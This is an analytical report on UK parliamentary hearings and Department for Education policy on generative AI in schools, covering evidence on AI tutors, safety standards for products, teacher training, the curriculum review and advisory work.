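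Another weakness, Monis-Weston told MPs in 2026, was that many early studies of AI tutors had narrowed their results to the children who used the tool properly. Suppose a school gives a tutor to 100 pupils and only 20 use it as instructed. Those 20 gain ten marks over the term, while the other 80 gain two, the same as pupils in a school without the tutor. A company that counts only the 20 can advertise an advantage of eight marks, but the average advantage across all 100 pupils is 1.6. Even that may be too generous, because pupils who follow the instructions are probably keener and might have done better anyway.

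Luckin claimed in 2026 that "well-designed tools, carefully implemented" can have a positive impact. This is probably true but hard to disprove, because anyone can blame a disappointing trial on the design or the school. Researchers need to say in advance what counts as good design and good implementation. Bastani and colleagues did this for design by testing two versions of the same chatbot.

Selwyn told MPs they would never find evidence that adding a technology to a school system raises results across it, because lessons differ in too many ways. He called the rush to prove that generative AI improves learning "pseudoscientific at best". In *AI is exposing the limits of education’s ‘what works’ obsession*, Leaton Gray (2026) makes the related argument that better evidence about interventions is not the same as overcoming disadvantage.

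Selwyn overstated his doubts about individual products. When researchers assign enough pupils or classes at random, other differences between the groups tend to even out, which is how the Turkish trial could detect harm. He was right that a result from one school may not hold across a country. Roberts, who helps run the government's AI tutoring programme, said some trials find gains for higher attainers and others for lower attainers. Selwyn's doubts also apply to claims of harm, including Luckin's.

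Selwyn had more direct evidence on what happens in classrooms. He said that US schools often put pupils in front of an AI tutor for an hour or two so that the teacher can help those who are struggling, but that teachers spend much of that time keeping the software running, like staff at supermarket self-service tills. Luckin preferred AI tutors to support an adult, and cited a small case study in Manchester in which a teaching assistant used one to help a pupil.

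### Inclusion

In 2023 Luckin described a "horrible" future in which AI would teach most children because it was cheap, with "some minders looking after them", while those who could afford it would have human teachers who used AI well. Christodoulou thought this unlikely because pupils had wanted to get back to school after the pandemic, though pupils may not get to choose. Monis-Weston warned in 2026 that schools in disadvantaged areas, which struggle to recruit specialist teachers, might get AI tutors instead. Pupils at these schools often have the least help at home and the most need for an adult they trust.

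Luckin told the all-party group in September 2023 that she still believed AI could bring greater equality. In July 2026 she told MPs that she had believed this for most of her academic career, but that "it is not rolling out that way at the moment". She had argued for three decades that AI could have this effect, so the concession was important, although she gave no figures.

Other evidence supports her in part. Josh Hillman of the Nuffield Foundation, which funds education research, told the same hearing that around 45% of families with children lack the combination of devices, connection and digital skills they need. Wonkhe found that the gap between free and paid tools disadvantages poorer students where courses expect them to use AI. Luckin's advice to expect more of students who use AI could make this worse, unless their universities pay for the tools. But students with dyslexia, ADHD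 and related conditions described AI as the most effective support they had found, often more useful than their university's formal adjustments.

### Regulators and the committees' reports

On the day of the 2023 hearing, the government published a White Paper that left AI to existing regulators instead of creating a new one. Luckin worried that these regulators lacked the in-depth knowledge to do the job well. When the chair, Greg Clark, asked whether bodies other than Ofsted and Ofqual should be involved, she could not point to any that understood both education and AI. Christodoulou shared the worry but saw existing regulators as the quickest option because Ofqual had already looked at AI marking. She said an organisation that set up a working group in a year's time might find almost every student using the technology. Glanville, who had worked at Ofqual, also preferred regulators that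 already understood education.

Luckin thought technology companies held too much power and that only public understanding could change this. She suggested using the development of regulation to educate people, perhaps through the White Paper's "sandbox", a supervised setting for testing new products. She had not yet read the White Paper, and did not say who would take part or what they would learn. In September she gave the all-party group a more concrete plan for community hubs, in which companies would work with local and educational organisations. She argued that changing the curriculum "would take ages". The Big Innovation Centre nevertheless put a national AI literacy curriculum first among the recommendations in its brief on the meeting. Hubs might open sooner and could also teach adults, but they would mostly reach people who chose to come, while a curriculum reaches nearly every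 child.

The science committee, by then called the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published an interim report in August 2023. The report set out twelve challenges for governing AI, including bias, privacy and the difficulty of explaining a model's output, but none was specific to schools. The committee also urged ministers to introduce a short AI bill that autumn. They did not, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in October that the UK would not rush to regulate.

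The final report of May 2024 came closer to Luckin's concern. It said the £10 million the government had promised to prepare regulators for AI was clearly not enough. This criticism fits her evidence, since regulators need money to hire and train people who understand AI, but it applied to regulators in every sector and she was one of many witnesses. Parliament dissolved for a general election two days after publication, leaving the reply to the next government.

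In early November 2026, the inquiry page for the Education Committee's *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education* listed three hearings and no report, so ministers had no recommendations to answer. The committee appears to have published no written evidence from Luckin, so her answers in July are her only known contribution to the inquiry.

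## The Department for Education's generative AI work and what it did

Soon after giving evidence to MPs in March 2023, Luckin spoke to the government's Open Innovation Team, which the Department for Education (DfE) had asked to study the opportunities and risks of generative AI. The team heard from 14 academics and ed tech developers in May and June, then interviewed educators from 23 institutions in August and September. The DfE published the findings in *Generative AI in education* in January 2024.

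### The 2024 study

The team quoted Luckin by name once. She described panic, anxiety and some excitement about generative AI, and said it "will fundamentally change education". The rest of the study combines the experts' views, so readers can't tell which findings came from her.

Teachers said the main benefit was saving time. They used chatbots to draft lesson materials, reports and letters to parents, and some saved several hours on a task. Others adapted worksheets for pupils with special educational needs or translated them for pupils learning English. One said AI helped pupils with ADHD to start work. The team recruited some of these teachers from respondents to a DfE call for evidence, so enthusiasts were probably over-represented.

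The interviewees also worried about cheating, data privacy and pupils coming to depend on AI. In surveys the team collected, 42% of teachers had used generative AI for school work by November 2023, up from 17% in April, but 76% were not confident about advising pupils on it. Estimates of the share of pupils using it for schoolwork ranged from 14% to 67%. Access was also unequal. In an earlier survey, 17% of teachers in independent schools had used it for work, compared with 9% in state schools.

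Experts warned that most studies of ed tech were small and often measured how long pupils used a product instead of what they learned. They also warned that companies might exaggerate. Yet the team included a case study of Noodle Factory, a company whose representative was among the 14 experts, and repeated a claim from its website that teachers save at least half their time. The team said where the claim came from but offered no independent check.

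The study ended with eight recommendations, which the experts and educators had suggested and the team had expanded.

| Recommendation, January 2024 | Main government action by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Write a long-term strategy | A policy paper and a timeline of measures |
| Set up forums for teachers, students and experts | An advisory council, a task group and an international summit |
| Build better evidence | Trials of AI tutors and principles for using evidence |
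| Update guidance on cheating, assessment and curricula | A new curriculum from 2028, with exams kept |
| Prepare pupils for changing jobs | Plans for a broader computing GCSE and a possible AI qualification |
| Protect safety, privacy and data | Product safety standards |
| Widen access and advice | Free training materials and an AI tutoring programme |
| Clarify intellectual property and consider help for publishers | Rules on using pupils' and teachers' work to train AI |

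The strategy is the weakest of these. The UK government's *AI in education* lists measures with their dates, from broadband standards to surveys, but the plan requested in the study was meant to consider how AI might change the role of teachers and the classroom itself.

### Guidance for schools

The DfE had a position on generative AI before the team began its interviews. It published its first statement on 29 March 2023, the same day that Luckin and Christodoulou gave evidence, so their evidence cannot have shaped it. In the October version, *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023), the DfE told schools that access to AI "is not a substitute for having knowledge in our long-term memory". Pupils need knowledge to write a good prompt and to check the answer. This position is much closer to Christodoulou's argument than to Luckin's.

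The October version also covered intellectual property. It said that, unless a copyright exemption applies, schools must not let a company train AI on a pupil's original work without consent, which must come from a parent if the pupil is under 18. The rule came three months before the study that recommended more work on the subject.

In August 2025 the Department for Education added a summary of Ofsted's guidance on how inspectors consider AI. One person had told the Open Innovation Team that they wanted to press ahead with AI but feared inspectors would penalise the school for taking risks.

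Most decisions still fall to schools. Olivia Bailey, a junior education minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that any use of AI should be "carefully considered and assessed" (Bailey, 2026, *Primary Education*). A head teacher could follow that advice and still not know whether to let a 13-year-old use a chatbot for history homework. In a National Education Union survey cited by Pote (2026), 66% of teachers said their school had no policy on pupils' use of AI.

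The DfE has since paid for more specific advice. In August 2026 it awarded a consultancy £300,000 to write national standards on how teachers should use AI and other technology, as reported in Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026).

### Product safety standards

Teachers interviewed for the 2024 study had asked for a kitemark or a list of approved products. The Department for Education instead published *Generative AI* (2025), a set of standards for the companies that make the products, on 22 January 2025. A year later it added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Bridget Phillipson, then education secretary, said the update was meant "to get ahead of emerging harms", as Chantler-Hicks reported in Schools Week.

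The section on cognitive development deals with the offloading that Luckin had warned MPs about. The Department for Education expects products for learners to withhold full answers by default. A pupil who asks for 1/2 + 1/3 should get a hint or be asked to try the first step, and should see the whole solution only after a genuine attempt. The software should also report to teachers how often each pupil tries to get it to do the thinking for them.

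This is close to the design of GPT Tutor in the Turkish trial, which avoided most of the harm that ordinary ChatGPT did but taught pupils no more than a textbook. The standards may therefore protect pupils without helping them to learn more.

Detecting offloading will be difficult. One of the signs the DfE lists is a pupil pasting text into an answer box. A pupil who drafted the answer in another program would trigger the warning, but one who typed out a chatbot's answer from a phone would not.

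Other rules are meant to stop pupils from becoming attached to the software. Products should avoid flattery, phrases such as "I think" and attempts to prolong a conversation, and should have time limits that pupils can't override. They should also detect signs of distress, including a rise in use at night, and alert the school's safeguarding lead when necessary. The DfE tells companies to store as little personal data as possible, but a product has to monitor pupils closely and analyse what they write to detect distress.

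The standards are guidance, although some of the laws they refer to, such as those on data protection, are binding. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, welcomed the update but suspected that many tools already in schools would not yet meet it. There is no official certificate for tools that meet the standards, but in April 2026 the government said it was "considering consulting" on a certification scheme, according to Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education*.

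### Training for teachers

In 2017 Luckin complained to the Lords that the government was funding training for computing teachers but nothing equivalent for teachers of other subjects. The DfE's free training materials, published on 10 June 2025 and updated in May 2026, are for all staff. They explain how generative AI works and how to use it in class, and a separate set helps school leaders plan. The DfE recommends that everyone take the module *Safe use of generative AI in education* (2025), which covers risks to safety, data and intellectual property. The DfE produced the materials with the Chiltern Learning Trust, which runs schools, and the Chartered College of Teaching, according to Whole School SEND's *Artificial Intelligence guidance for schools updated*.

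The government promoted the launch mainly as a way to cut teachers' workload (Tes, *DfE sets out how schools can 'safely' use AI*, 2025). Luckin later told MPs that saving time was the wrong question.

In a Royal Society survey, only 14% of teachers were confident in all three of explaining how AI works, using it safely and discussing its effects on society, according to Donald (2026), in *AI and Inequalities in Schools*. In schools with many pupils on free school meals, about 42% of teachers said that AI literacy was often not taught at all, compared with 33% in schools with fewer such pupils. The training materials are available to both groups of schools, but teachers need time to use them. In an earlier DfE survey, 66% of teachers said that lack of time kept them from professional training.

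### Lesson planning and curriculum content

The DfE also pays for AI tools directly. In 2023 it promised Oak National Academy up to £2 million to improve and expand its AI tools for teachers. One result was Aila, a lesson planner that Oak released in September 2024. A teacher chooses a subject, age group and topic, and Aila drafts the aims, explanations and quizzes in stages, drawing on Oak's existing lessons. The teacher can correct each stage before the next, and so makes more of the decisions than with a chatbot that writes the whole lesson at once.

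The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests teaching methods, arranged a trial of Aila. Its earlier trial of ChatGPT, with 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools in England, gives some idea of what a lesson planner like Aila might achieve. Teachers who used ChatGPT with a guide spent about 56 minutes a week planning the lessons in the trial, compared with about 81 minutes for the others. A panel of experts reviewed a sample of the materials and saw no difference in quality. This is good evidence that AI can save time, but the trial did not measure what pupils learned.

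In August 2024 the government announced a £3 million "content store" for companies that build AI tools. It would hold curriculum guidance, lesson plans and anonymised pupils' work, because a general language model may have little information about what English schools teach. The government said access to this material had raised a model's accuracy in its tests from 67% to 92%. Those figures measure the model's output, and the effect on pupils has yet to be tested. The DfE is now working on a version of the national curriculum that software can read directly, but in mid-2026 the work was still at the "discovery" stage, the first phase of a government digital project.

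### AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils

The largest plan is to give AI tutors to pupils whose families can't afford private tuition. Ministers announced it in January 2026 and said it could benefit up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils in years 9 and 10 (ages 13 to 15) within two years. By mid-2026 the programme was still choosing companies and designing products.

The government's *AI Classroom Tutors* page says that eight companies, called pioneers, will develop their tools with partner schools. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reported the selection of six British companies in June. The tools are to follow pupils' class lessons and show teachers what each pupil has not understood. The government has promised trials that measure learning, including the effects on disadvantaged pupils, and says it will share the companies' findings with their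 competitors.

The department is also writing benchmarks, standard tests of how AI models respond to typical classroom situations. For example, a model might have to help a pupil who has tried to add two fractions by adding the top numbers together and the bottom numbers together. Teachers would agree in advance what a good response looks like. The government wants models to meet a minimum standard before schools try them. It says the results are not meant to help schools choose products for now, so they don't meet the request for an approved list.

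Human tutors have asked the DfE to consult them before it introduces AI tutoring tools. They fear that the tools will lack human oversight and put children's safety at risk, as Kenney reported in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (2026). The DfE's plans partly address these concerns, since teachers are helping to design the tools and the safety standards require alerts when a pupil may be at risk. But a teacher who receives an alert is not supervising the session. Luckin, too, preferred that AI tutors support an adult.

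The choice of comparison group will matter in the trials. The government's subsidy for human tutoring in schools ended in summer 2024, so many pupils who get an AI tutor would otherwise have no tutor. If they learn more than similar pupils with no extra help, the programme may be worthwhile. A trial would need a third group, with human tutors, to show whether an AI tutor is as good as the tutoring the government used to subsidise.

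Research on the risks started five months after ministers announced the tutoring programme. In June 2026 the Education Endowment Foundation opened a £2.5 million fund to study how AI affects how pupils learn, including whether they are offloading their thinking. The foundation called this an "urgent evidence gap", according to Kenney (2026), in *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*.

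### The curriculum and assessment review

In July 2024 the new Labour government asked Becky Francis, then head of the Education Endowment Foundation, to review England's curriculum and assessment. According to Tes, the DfE said the review would look for ways to improve assessment "while protecting the important role of examinations". Before the review had taken any evidence, this ruled out Luckin's long-term aim of relying much less on final exams.

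The Curriculum and Assessment Review published its final report in November 2025. It kept exams as the main way to assess GCSEs and recommended cutting the time pupils spend in them by at least 10%. The government agreed, and expected the average pupil to spend two and a half to three fewer hours in exams. Shorter exams may reduce the stress that Luckin complained about, but they test pupils in the same way. The review also saw generative AI as a risk to coursework and a reason to keep exams, although Luckin had argued that ChatGPT exposed what was wrong with them.

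The government's plans were closer to her advice on computing. The government said it would replace the computer science GCSE with a broader one in computing, and would explore a qualification in data science and AI for students aged 16 to 18. Both Luckin and Berry had told the Lords that the existing subject was too narrow. The government also planned to teach pupils more about digital technology and how to recognise misinformation. In 2018 ministers had refused to reopen the curriculum for such changes.

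Luckin was one of many who asked for them. The trade association techUK had urged the review to prepare pupils for an economy that uses AI (techUK, *What does the Curriculum and Assessment Review mean for technology and computing*, 2025). Schools are due to start teaching the new curriculum in September 2028, nearly six years after ChatGPT's release.

### The call for a taskforce

In September 2026 Anthony Seldon, Luckin's co-founder at the Institute for Ethical AI in Education, and the investor Tim Bunting argued that this was too slow and that England was "trying to educate for an AI-less world that no longer exists". Their main proposal was to temporarily move responsibility for AI in education from the DfE to a "rapid response unit" under an outside expert (Lucas, 2026, *AI Taskforce needed in Department for Education, says report*).

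By July the government already had an "educational AI Taskforce" of experts, but its job was to help deliver the benchmarks, while Seldon and Bunting wanted a unit that would take charge of policy. In January, Bailey had told Parliament that the DfE was taking "comprehensive action" on AI (Bailey, 2026, *Schools*). The DfE has produced a lot of guidance. Its work is slower where it needs trials or new qualifications, and a new unit would face the same delays unless it acted on less evidence.

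Seldon and Bunting also wanted Ofsted to downgrade schools with weak AI strategies. That would get headteachers' attention, but inspectors would need to know what a good strategy is, and the national standards the DfE was funding were still being written. Schools might also write a policy for the inspectors and change little in the classroom.

### Luckin's role inside the department

Beyond the 2023 interview, Luckin can advise the DfE more regularly as a member of its Science Advisory Council, a group of up to 12 unpaid experts set up in 2024. According to the DfE, the council can suggest subjects but works only on those the department's chief scientific adviser approves.

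Luckin briefed the council on AI research in January 2025, at a meeting where officials also presented the department's AI strategy (Department for Education, 2025). The discussion was private. According to the minutes, no member declared a conflict of interest over that day's agenda. A declaration from Luckin would have been useful because her company sells advice on AI in education, though she may already have listed the company in the council's register of interests.

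At the April meeting, Luckin declared that she had been invited to join a DfE group on AI and ed tech linked to the curriculum review, according to minutes from the Department for Education (2025). This was probably the group launched the month before to advise on preparing pupils for a world with AI, as reported in Education Business' *Digital, AI and Technology Task Group launches* (2025). The council also discussed the review's interim report at the meeting, but the published summary does not record what any member said.

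In September 2026 the council's working group on AI and digital education produced eight principles for making policy when technology changes faster than researchers can study it. The Department for Education's *Evidence-informed policymaking and fast-changing technology* (2026) credits them to the group as a whole. Luckin is the council's specialist in AI and education, so she may well have contributed, but her membership does not prove that she did.

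Athene Donald, the physicist who chairs the council, says the principles explain how to combine different kinds of evidence, judge their limits and revise conclusions as new results arrive. The council calls this "Bayesian Evidence Accumulation". Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that an AI tutor improves long-term learning. The company then publishes a favourable study of its own. If companies publish such studies for 80% of tutors that work and 60% of those that don't, Bayes' rule gives

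(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.36

so the study should raise the officials' estimate only from 30% to 36%. Now suppose the favourable result came from an independent trial instead, of a kind that succeeds for 80% of tutors that work and only 10% of those that don't. The estimate would rise to about 77%. Officials would have to judge these percentages for themselves, and people who already favour a product may be too generous.

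Donald adds that policymakers should ask whether a tool helps pupils in the long term or only with the questions they are working on, and whether it works differently for disadvantaged pupils. Luckin had raised the first question with MPs in July. Officials could apply the principles to the tutoring programme by deciding, before the trials finish, which results would lead them to stop it.
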